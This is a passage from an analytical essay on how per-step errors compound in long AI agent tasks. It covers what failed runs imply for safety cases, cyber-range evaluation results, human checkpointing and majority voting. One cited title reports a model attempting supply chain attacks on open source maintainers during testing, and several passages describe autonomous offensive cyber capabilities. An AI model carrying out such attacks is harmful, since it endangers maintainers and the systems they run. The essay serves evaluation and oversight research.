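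The last row is for an agent that failed all 20 runs. The 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 14%, because an agent with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Over 50 steps, a 14% success rate corresponds to a per-step rate of 96%, so the agent could be getting up to 96% of single steps right. More runs lower this per-step bound only slowly. After 1,000 straight failures, the upper bound on end-to-end success would be 0.3%, but the per-step rate could still be as high as 89%.

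If the agent repairs some of its errors, p is the share of steps that end up right, which is higher than the share it gets right at the first attempt. For example, an agent with an implied rate of 91% that repairs four in five of its errors gets about 56% of steps right at the first attempt.

### One impossible step gives the same score

An agent that does 49 steps perfectly but can never do the fiftieth gets the same score as an agent that can't do any of them, which is zero. The formula gives the same result for both because it returns a geometric mean, which one very low value can reduce as much as many moderately low ones. A 1% score on a 50-step task could come from an agent that gets each step right 91% of the time, or from one that does 49 steps perfectly and the remaining one once in a hundred attempts.

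Both of these agents could be very useful to a person working alongside them. The person would have to catch a mistake in about one step in eleven from the agent that is 91% reliable throughout. If the agent has one weak step, the person would have to do that step or get it done elsewhere.

How much the second agent helps people depends on which step it can't do. It hardly helps them if it fails at the step that stops most people, but if it fails at something routine, such as operating a clumsy website, they can do that step themselves and the low score gives no reassurance. An inability argument based on a bottleneck therefore needs evidence that the people in question can't get past the bottleneck either.

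### Pooling tasks makes the average look better

Test suites usually report one success rate for many tasks, and inferring a per-step success rate from that pooled score introduces another error. Suppose that half of the tasks in a suite have a per-step success rate of 0.99 and half have 0.80, and that every task has 50 steps. The agent completes 60.5% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, so its pooled score is 30%. Calculating the per-step rate from that score gives 0.976, but the true mean is 0.895.

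The implied per-step success rate is too high because nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks. When tasks are equally long, differences in difficulty between them always push the implied rate up. Differences between steps within a task make it too low, because the geometric mean of the steps' success rates is never above their arithmetic mean. Real suites have both kinds of variation, as METR's mixed results for GPT-5 on tasks of similar length suggest, so a pooled score could imply a per-step rate that is too high or too low.

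### What a score does establish

A run succeeds only if every needed step succeeds, so the end-to-end success rate is a lower bound on the success rate at each needed step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. For example, an agent that completes a task 30% of the time gets each needed step right at least 30% of the time when it got the earlier ones right. This holds even if success rates differ between steps and errors aren't independent.

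An agent's end-to-end success rate is a lower bound on its success rate at each step the task requires. This bound is informative when an agent scores 90% end to end, because it must then succeed at least 90% of the time at every required step, but a score of 1% guarantees only a 1% success rate at each step and so reveals very little.

A low score limits how reliable the weakest step can be, because that step's success rate can't exceed the geometric mean of the success rates for all the steps. If an agent fails a 50-step task 20 times out of 20, we can be 95% confident that at least one step goes wrong at least 4% of the time. An agent that gets a step wrong 4% of the time can still usually do it, so showing that an agent can't do a particular step takes other evidence.

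### How safety cases move from failed tasks to missing capability

Inability arguments usually appear inside a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early AI safety cases to rely mostly on inability arguments because these are relatively well established. It also expected these arguments to become less useful as models crossed dangerous thresholds.

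*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a standard structure. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists strategies by which the model or its users could cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks that are safe to run and that any model able to carry out the strategies could also do. Developers show that the model fails these tasks even after training on human demonstrations of them, and that it will keep failing them while in use.

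Failure on a proxy task is stronger evidence when the task closely matches the strategy. If the strategy requires the model to complete a long chain of actions alone, failing at a similar chain is good evidence that the model can't carry it out. But Clymer and colleagues explicitly include strategies in which people use the model. A long task that the model must finish alone is a poor proxy for those, because the model could fail it through scattered errors that a user would have fixed.

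Their own examples mostly avoid this problem because they are short. In the example of a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, the proxy is a set of questions on the subject, with a pass mark of 50%. A wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next, so a low score on such a test is much stronger evidence of missing knowledge than a low score on a 50-step task.

Clymer and colleagues also ask developers to demonstrate a "margin of safety", such as by testing the model on component tasks and on easier versions of the dangerous task. Compounding is a strong reason to do this, because an agent can seem far from dangerous on the full task while getting most steps right. If an agent succeeds at 1% of attempts on a 50-step task, halving its failure rate per step raises that to 11%, halving it again raises it to 33%, and a third halving raises it to 58%. Component tests would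 have shown from the start that the agent got 91% of steps right.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller version for cyberattacks. Its example concerns a person with some technical background but no security expertise. The developer claims that the model "cannot uplift" this person, meaning it can't raise their performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice or better. To support the claim, the developer tests the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text. The developer sets the pass marks by estimating or measuring how well people at each level do without the model.

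This template defines the danger as assistance to a person, but much of the evidence may come from a model working alone. Goemans and colleagues describe both automated tests, in which an evaluator may give the model some hints, and human uplift experiments, in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help. They consider automated tests necessary because a skilled attacker could build an agent that achieves more than a person chatting with the model. But they also conclude that an inability case is less credible without reliable uplift data, which is expensive and hard to collect. Volunteers in an experiment may be less skilled or determined than real attackers.

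Capture-the-flag scoring also makes it harder to infer competence at single steps from a low score. Goemans and colleagues like these challenges because they are simple to grade, since the solver either finds the flag or doesn't. They note that evaluators can usually convert even complex multi-step exercises into this format. The conversion simplifies grading by discarding information about which steps the model completed.

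### What developers' frameworks require

OpenAI made the inability argument in the April 2025 version of its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*. It wrote that its models' "own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, but that it expected this to change soon.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so it had to rely on safeguards there. It judged that none of them reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. This standard is cautious because it treats a missing demonstration as weak evidence that a model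 lacks a capability. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also regards any single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, which guards against reading too much into one bad result.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also lists capability thresholds that would call for stronger safeguards. Under a May 2025 version, since replaced, Anthropic could deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Whether an end-to-end score can measure that distance depends on each threshold's wording. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources. A state programme has experts who can check a model's work and take over where it gets stuck, so a model's failure to finish such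 work on its own is weak evidence that it is far from this threshold.

### When the autonomous score is the right evidence

Some thresholds do concern what a model does alone. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity by autonomously finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The end-to-end score measures almost exactly what matters for that kind of harm, because an attempt ruined by small errors fails just as surely as one where the model lacks the knowledge. It would also be a mistake, then, to dismiss a score of 1% because the model gets each step right 91% of the time.

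This is a good defence of autonomous tests, but the cause of the failures still matters because an attacker can try again. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. At 14%, the upper bound after 20 failures, 15 attempts have about a 90% chance. But an agent that fails because one step is impossible for it will fail every time. Repeated attempts also cost money and may alert the target, so these figures overstate the danger where defenders are watching.

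Progress also affects the two kinds of failure differently. General improvements in reliability would quickly raise the score of an agent whose errors are scattered across steps. An agent that always fails at the same step would score zero until it learned that step, and might then jump to a high score.

### Steps and completions on the UK's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports both the steps agents complete and their full completions. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, is a chain of 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

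The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and those for the open model GLM-5.2 come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. The figures for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and for the leading American models come from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The last column gives the calculated share of runs that would reach the end if a model had the same success rate at every step and the first failure ended the run. The rate used for each model is the one that would produce its average number of steps.

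| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions | Completions expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Leading US models (July) | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, but it completed half of the chain on average. Its completion score alone would not distinguish it from a model that never got past the first step. Kimi K3 got only one step further on average, but because it finished once, a pass-or-fail report would put the two models in different categories.

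Every model completed the chain less often than a constant success rate per step predicts. With ten runs per model, any one of these gaps could easily be chance, but they are all in the same direction. The failed runs also got further than expected. Mythos Preview's seven failures averaged about 18 steps, whereas a constant rate predicts 13 or 14. This suggests that the later steps are harder than the early ones, or that a few difficult steps cause many of the failures.

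A third possibility is that the runs ended too soon. AISI gave each run a budget of 100 million tokens and found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. An agent on a range can often retry a failed step, so an unfinished run may mean that the agent ran out of budget rather than made a fatal mistake. The per-step rates behind the table therefore depend on the token budget.

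When GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, AISI wrote that step-by-step records alone don't show whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't keep up its planning over a long attack. So even a step-by-step record couldn't settle whether GLM-5.2 had hit a bottleneck or was generally weak at long tasks.

AISI's shorter tests, which measure separate skills, provide some indirect evidence. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on these tests but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. We would expect this if GLM-5.2 had the skills but was worse at sustaining a long attack, although AISI gives the comparison less weight because it has so few ranges.

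GPT-5.5 is a clearer case. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in the short suite on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed a token limit. Yet it completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 runs. Since GPT-5.5 almost never fails the separate tests, it probably doesn't fail the chain because it lacks a basic skill. Still, the short suite covers only some of the abilities a real attack requires, so the chain may contain a step that no separate test resembles.

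A second range, Cooling Tower, shows how an early obstacle can hide a model's ability at later steps. The range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, so the attempts barely tested it on the later steps. In May, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version was stronger in general, so its success doesn't prove that the April version could have done the industrial steps. But an evaluator who had recorded the April failure as a missing capability would have been wrong about the model within about a month.

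### The latest results

AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no route built in for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its last run.

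We can learn far more about single steps from end-to-end successes than from failures. If an agent succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs, the 95% lower bound on its end-to-end success rate is 78%. Any step that every successful route requires must therefore have a conditional success rate of at least 78%, however many steps the task has.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and the more likely reason seems to be that it lacked a skill the Astra models have. Accumulated errors could also explain the failures, but the error rate per step would then have to fall very sharply between models. If the attack took 50 steps and Sol's true success rate was 1%, reaching 78% would mean cutting the failure rate per step from 8.8% to 0.5%. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which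 AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. This behavior is consistent with a new skill, but the earlier ranges may not have required it.

The results could overstate or understate the agents' ability. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to alerts on the network, and a configuration fault gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. But Zorz notes that more computation, better scaffolding or a person steering the agent could all have improved the results.

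### Telling compounding from a missing skill

Evaluators could learn a lot from where failed runs stop. If an agent has a 91% chance of getting each of 50 steps right, its failures should be scattered, with many of them early. Two failed runs would stop at the same step about 5% of the time, and three would do so about once in 350 cases. Three runs that all fail at step 17 are therefore strong evidence that step 17 is unusually hard, provided the test isn't broken there. An average such as "16 steps completed" doesn't show this pattern, because ten runs could produce it by all stopping at the same step or by stopping at many different ones.

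An agent may fail at a hard step because it lacks the skill, or because it has lost track of something by the time it gets there. Evaluators could find out which by starting fresh runs just before the step, with all the earlier work done correctly. If the fresh agent succeeds, it has the skill, and the long run before the step caused the failures. If it fails 20 times out of 20, the 95% upper bound on its success rate at that step is 14%. Twenty failures on a full 50-step task would be much weaker evidence of incompetence at single steps, because they are consistent with a success rate of 96% per step.

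However, restarting partway through a task removes the agent's notes and earlier reasoning, and Pai and Xian found that a model's success could collapse without them. A failed restart is convincing evidence only if the agent receives everything it needs to continue.

Evaluators can also give an agent the answer to a step they suspect is a bottleneck and see how much the final score improves. *RangeFactory* (2026) ran a similar test with four models on automatically generated cyber ranges. All four succeeded substantially more often when they were told which services to target and which known flaws those services had, so finding that information had been an obstacle. But even with this help, the best model failed on nearly half of the ranges.

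Some of the remaining failures in those runs came after the first objective. Depending on the model, between 53% and 75.5% of the runs that reached the first objective went on to complete the chain. The weakest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 23.5% of its runs overall and 53% of those that reached the first objective, which means that about 44% got that far. It lost more than half of its runs before the first objective and nearly half of the rest afterwards, so a single early bottleneck can't explain its low score. The 53% probably overstates its competence at the later steps, because runs on easier ranges are more likely to reach the first objective.

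A low score at a late milestone can also reflect failures at earlier ones. In the UK AISI / CAISI assessment, Kimi K3 never reached the highest of several milestones on 41 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. This suggests Kimi K3 lacks a skill needed at the last stage if it often reached the milestone just below, but if it rarely got that close, the tasks hardly tested that stage. The useful figure is the share of runs reaching one milestone that go on to reach the next.

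Clymer and colleagues recommend testing a model by training it on human demonstrations of a task. If the model still fails, they consider that strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least by the methods demonstrated. Developers can also apply this test to a single step that agents consistently fail. Training on that step alone would be more informative than training on the whole chain, because a model could improve a great deal at every step and still rarely finish the chain.

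None of these tests directly measures how much a model helps a person. An agent that can do a step alone may still be hard to use, and a person may get useful help with a step that the agent can't finish. Measuring that help takes an uplift experiment, which compares people with and without access to a model. AISI commissioned one from the research organisation RAND, whose *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes it as a study of how access to AI affects people below expert level. Zorz reports that AISI did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy tests could help a human attacker, so even a perfect autonomous score would leave that question open.

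## Why does a person checking intermediate steps break the multiplication?

An agent working alone has to get every step right, either at the first attempt or by repairing its own errors. If a person checks each step before the agent continues and sends back the wrong ones, the agent only has to get each step right eventually. A mistake then means repeating one step instead of failing the whole run.

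Take a task of 50 steps, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, and a person who never misjudges a step. Without the person, about one run in 194 succeeds. The average cost of one success, counted in attempts at single steps, depends on what happens after a mistake:

| After a wrong step | Formula | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes the run, fails and starts again | n / pⁿ | 9,702 | 3.8 million |
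| Someone stops the run at once and the agent starts again | (1/pⁿ − 1) / (1 − p) | 1,930 | 376,000 |
| The agent repeats only the wrong step | n / p | 56 | 111 |

In the middle row, the average run lasts only about ten steps, but the agent needs 194 runs. In the last row, each step takes 1/p attempts on average, and the agent never loses a finished step.

For the 50-step task, stopping bad runs early cuts the work needed for a success by a factor of five, and keeping the finished steps cuts it by another factor of 35. Only keeping the finished steps changes how the work grows with the length of the task. With restarts, doubling the length multiplies the work by about 200 or more. With a check at every step, the work only doubles.

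### Simon's two watchmakers

The social scientist Herbert Simon made the same point with a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so when the phone rings he loses only the unit he is working on.

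Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either of them adds a part. Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch, but he finishes nine out of ten of the units he starts. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora to make each watch.

That was a rough estimate, and the restart formula gives about two thousand. Simon counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts. That is the average loss when the phone rings, but most of Hora's attempts succeed and take ten parts' work.

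Simon used the parable mainly to argue that complex organisms could evolve much faster if there were stable forms along the way. It also applies to agents, except that a person can easily mistake a wrong step for a right one, whereas Tempus can't fail to notice that a watch has fallen apart.

### When the person misses some errors

Let the detection rate, d, be the chance that the person checking rejects a wrong step, and let f be the chance that they reject a correct one. The agent redoes each rejected step until the person accepts it, and each attempt is independent of the earlier ones.

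Suppose that d is 0.9 and f is 0.05. Out of 1,000 attempts at steps, 900 are right and the person accepts 855 of them. The other 100 are wrong and the person accepts ten. So 855 of the 865 accepted steps are right, or 98.8%. In general, the share of accepted steps that are right is:

q = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

The agent and the person complete the whole task correctly with probability qⁿ. The table keeps p at 0.9 and f at 0.05.

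| Detection rate (d) | Accepted steps that are right | Success over 50 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 90% | 0.5% | effectively 0 |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 6% | effectively 0 |
| 0.9 | 98.8% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 99.88% | 94% | 56% |
| 0.999 | 99.99% | 99% | 94% |

Unless the person catches every error, success still declines exponentially with the number of steps, but at the higher per-step success rate q instead of p. At a detection rate of 0.9, success falls to one half after about 60 steps instead of seven. The person has to miss a tenth as many errors to keep the same success rate on a task ten times as long.

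Passing a check multiplies the odds that a step is wrong by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is about 0.105 when d is 0.9 and f is 0.05. If d equals f, the odds don't change, so a person who rejects right and wrong steps equally often adds work without making the accepted steps more reliable.

False rejections also lower the success rate. When the person sends back a correct step, the agent has to redo it, and each new attempt is another chance to make an error that the person misses. If the person still catches 90% of wrong steps but rejects half of the right ones, the 50-step task takes 109 step attempts instead of 58, and success falls from 56% to 33%.

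In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove this formula and extend it to several checks on the same step. If two people check each step independently and both must accept it, the odds of an error shrink by the same factor twice. With two checkers who each catch 90% of errors, the agent has a 94% chance of success over 50 steps, about the same as with one checker who catches 99%.

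That calculation holds only if the two checkers miss different errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studied language models as judges of answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. People with the same training may also miss the same errors, and a second reader would then catch fewer than the formula predicts.

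### Sending a step back only once

Real reviewers lose patience. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models a check that allows one correction per flagged step and then moves on. The success rate per step becomes:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)dr

Here r is the chance that a correction repairs a wrong step, and b is the chance that it spoils a right one. If a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, r is 0.9 and b is 0.1 in the running example. Per-step success is then 97.65%, and success over 50 steps is 30%. Redoing each step until a version passes the check would give 56% over 50 steps.

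Second attempts can be much worse than first ones. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a model answered only about 28% of 1,319 questions correctly and tried again whenever an automatic detector flagged its answer. The detector flagged 473 wrong answers and 67 right ones. Retrying corrected 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) but made 50 of the right ones wrong (74.6%), for a net gain of eight questions.

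With those two rates in the formula, a check that catches 90% of errors would lower per-step success from 90% to just under 88%. An agent that gets 90% of steps right should retry far better than that model did, so this isn't a forecast. But a high detection rate helps little if the agent can't use a rejection to get the step right.

### How far apart to put the checks

Checking every step is tedious. One participant in a study of how people supervise agents said they would rather do the task themselves. The alternative is for someone to test the work only every k steps, at a checkpoint, before the agent continues. If a check fails, the agent goes back to the previous checkpoint and redoes all k steps.

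A segment of k steps is right with probability pᵏ, so with a perfect check the task takes an average of n/pᵏ step attempts and (n/k)/pᵏ checks. The last column of the table is for a check that catches 90% of wrong segments and rejects 5% of right ones.

| Steps between checks | Step attempts, perfect check | Number of checks, perfect check | Success, imperfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 | 56% |
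| 2 | 62 | 31 | 54% |
| 5 | 85 | 17 | 49% |
| 10 | 143 | 14 | 41% |
| 25 | 696 | 28 | 18% |
| 50 | 9,702 | 194 | 5% |

If a person checks every ten steps instead of every step, they make about 14 checks instead of 56, but the agent attempts 143 steps instead of 56. This is often worthwhile because an agent's time usually costs less than a person's. Spacing checks more than about ten steps apart increases both the number of checks and the agent's work, because most segments fail and have to be redone and checked again.

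The last row covers a reviewer who inspects only finished work. Nearly every result is bad, so even if the reviewer catches 90% of the bad ones, only about 5% of the results they accept are right. If the same reviewer checked every step, the figure would be 56%. This comparison assumes that errors are as easy to spot in a long segment as in a single step. They are probably harder to spot, which would make late checks look even worse.

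Zhao and colleagues work out the best spacing when a perfect check costs as much as c steps:

k* = ½ (√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(p)

At p = 0.9, the best spacing is about three steps if a check takes as much work as one step, and about five if it takes as much as five. It never exceeds 9.5 steps, however much work a check takes. As agents improve, checks can move further apart, but when errors are rare, the best spacing grows only with the square root of the number of steps between errors. If a check takes as much work as five steps, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the best spacing from five steps to 20, and raising it to 0.999 increases it to 68.

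Computer engineers have used a similar square-root rule since the 1970s to decide how often a machine should save its work in case it crashes. Their rule puts saves about 1.4 times as far apart as checks, because a crash is noticed immediately and loses half a segment on average, whereas a hidden error wastes the whole segment.

To test the formula, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra work through 16-step arithmetic chains on which it got about 5% of steps wrong, with a program as the checker. They counted each check as one, four or sixteen steps' worth of work. Of the spacings they tried, the one that took the least total work was a check every four, eight and sixteen steps respectively, as they had predicted. This supports the formula for spacing checks, but the program recognised every error, so the test doesn't show how well people catch them.

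The formula also depends on a check taking the same time however much work it covers. If a reviewer must reread every step, and checking ten steps takes ten times as long as checking one, batching saves no time and the best spacing between checks is one step. Batching helps only when part of the time is fixed, such as the time spent putting down other work and remembering what the task was.

### How much time checks save people

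Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, measured the saving with 48 participants. A simulated agent filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The researchers chose the checkpoints with a model that assumed per-step success rates between 87.5% and 93%. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once checking along the way and once checking only at the end.

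Intermediate checks shortened the average task from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%). They reduced the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Individual checks were also 38% quicker, because people had less to look through. This suggests much of the time a check takes grows with the amount of work it covers.

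People saved only 13.5%, compared with the more than hundredfold reduction in the table above, because nobody in the experiment had to start again. Participants who found a bad result at the end went back through the record, marked the first wrong step, and had the agent continue from there. In the 50-step example, that procedure takes about 192 step attempts, while starting over each time takes 9,702.

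Most of the benefit comes from keeping a record of each step and being able to return to it. Checking earlier saves the work the agent would otherwise build on an error, which is why it made the most difference when the error came early. The tasks were short and each had at most one planted error, so the experiment can't show how the saving grows on tasks with many errors.

### Can the person see the error?

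A check catches an error only if the error is visible at the checkpoint, and many errors stay hidden for a long time. Wang and colleagues had a language model trace 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to their first fault. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it showed in the output was 67% of the run's length. A person who checked only whether the run seemed to be going well would have found little wrong for most of that delay.

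A careful reader could often have caught the error, because in 72% of the runs something in the record contradicted it before the run failed. In most of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. In the other 28%, the reader would probably have needed information from outside the record.

What the person looks at also matters. The most frequent error in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, the agent listed July 4th as the travel date it had selected, but the screenshot showed July 9th. Anyone who checked only the agent's list of actions would have approved the step.

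A person who can see every step must still be able to judge whether it is right. In the preliminary study, which had eight participants and 40 trials, people failed to identify an error in five trials. Two involved hotel bookings where it was unclear what counted as wrong, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In the other three, people saw that the cooking game had gone badly but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

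Judging a step is often easier than doing it. Someone who can't program can still see whether a web page loads. But a layperson can't tell whether some other steps succeeded, and their detection rate, d, may be hardly better than guessing on those steps. This limits how much a novice gains from an agent. An expert and a novice using the same agent have the same p, but the expert's d can be far higher. Over 50 steps, raising d from 0.5 to 0.99 raises the success rate from 6% to 94%.

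### Can the agent go back and do better?

Hora keeps his finished units when the phone interrupts him. The equivalent for an agent is a saved copy of the files, data and notes from the last checkpoint. Restoring that copy can't unsend an email or bring back an experiment whose only copy was deleted, so a person has to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them. Zhou and colleagues suggest making checks mandatory before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

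Returning an agent to an earlier state can even create new errors. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent may repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary payment software avoids this by attaching an identifying key to each request, so the receiving system can ignore duplicates. But an agent writes a new request each time, and that request may not match the old key.

The retry must also have a real chance of going differently. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent had a faulty plan or policy that it would have followed again. A person can help by explaining what was wrong instead of only rejecting the step. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study routinely did this before letting the agent continue.

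The formula for q assumes that retries are independent and all have the same chance of success, which isn't true of real retries. In an example Iyengar gives, the small language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would be expected to solve 96% of them at least once. The measured success rates implied only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

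Checkpoints may also make later steps more reliable, as starting fresh from a correct intermediate result did for Qwen3-8B.

### Steps that the agent cannot do

Retrying doesn't help much when the agent almost never gets a step right. Suppose that 49 of the 50 steps are as before, but the agent succeeds at the remaining one only 1% of the time. A person who catches 90% of errors will reject about eight attempts at that step on average, and the attempt they finally accept will be wrong 91% of the time. This step lowers the success rate for the whole task from 56% to 5%.

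*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes this pattern in programming, where tests act as the checker. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts. On the hard tasks that remain, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong, so more attempts can make the accepted work worse.

The person has to do such a step themselves or find a way around it. If they know in advance which step it is and do it correctly, the success rate returns to 57%. If they don't know, repeated rejections are a clue. In this example, an ordinary step fails the check three times in a row about once in 400 cases, while the hard step does so 71% of the time. A person who takes over after three rejections and does the step correctly completes the task about 42% of the time.

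The agent alone would complete this task about six times in 100,000 runs, so an evaluator could run it thousands of times without seeing a success. A person working with the same agent would have roughly an even chance of finishing if they could do one of the 50 steps themselves and caught nine in ten of the agent's errors on the rest.

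## Does catching errors step by step work in practice?

Software has taken step-by-step checking much further than people have. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used a small language model to solve a puzzle that takes more than a million moves, and every move in the final solution was right.

The puzzle was Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves.

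In earlier experiments by other researchers, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero with more disks. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that answers without reasoning first. It gets roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. At that rate, it would make about 1,000 errors on the 20-disk puzzle, so its chance of a perfect run without checks is effectively zero.

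### Voting on every move

The researchers used a fresh call to the model for each move. The call receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, and the software passes both to the next call. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. This fits Zhao's finding that restarting from a verified value restores a model's accuracy, since every call here is a restart.

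For each move, the software collects answers from separate calls and accepts one when it has k more votes than any other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. The accepted move is then right with probability:

q = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

We can see why by tracking the right answer's lead, which rises by one with each right vote and falls by one with each wrong vote until it reaches k or −k. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence where the right answer wins gives a sequence where it loses. The winning sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the losing one. That ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins.

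When p is 0.999, a lead of three cuts the chance of a wrong move from one in 1,000 to about one in a billion. To match that, a person checking the moves could miss no more than one error in a million. The table shows the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

| Chance that one vote is right (p) | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 98% |
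| 0.99 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 34% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.999 | effectively 0 | 35% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of k = 3. The average number of votes per move is about k/(2p − 1), or just over three here, so the whole puzzle needs about 3.15 million usable answers. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. At the same p, a task of a billion moves would need a lead of four.

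Voting on longer stretches costs much more, because two answers count as the same vote only if all their moves match. In the researchers' formula, making m moves per call multiplies the total cost by about 1/p^(m−1). If p is 0.999, that factor is 2.7 for stretches of 1,000 moves and about 22,000 for stretches of 10,000.

Before the full run, the researchers estimated its cost with each model from the model's price, error rate and answer length. They calculated that GPT-4.1-mini would cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models they considered. Reasoning models with higher prices would have cost more even if they never made a mistake, because the task still required a million moves.

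### Discarding suspicious answers

The voting formula assumes that errors are independent. If the model makes the same mistake whenever it sees a certain position, extra votes won't correct it.

To reduce such repeated errors, the software discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. In answers longer than about 700 tokens, the reasoning had often become confused, and accuracy fell to around 90%. Long answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, this should have happened on one or two moves in the whole puzzle. It happened much more often when the software accepted long answers and tried to repair the badly formatted ones.

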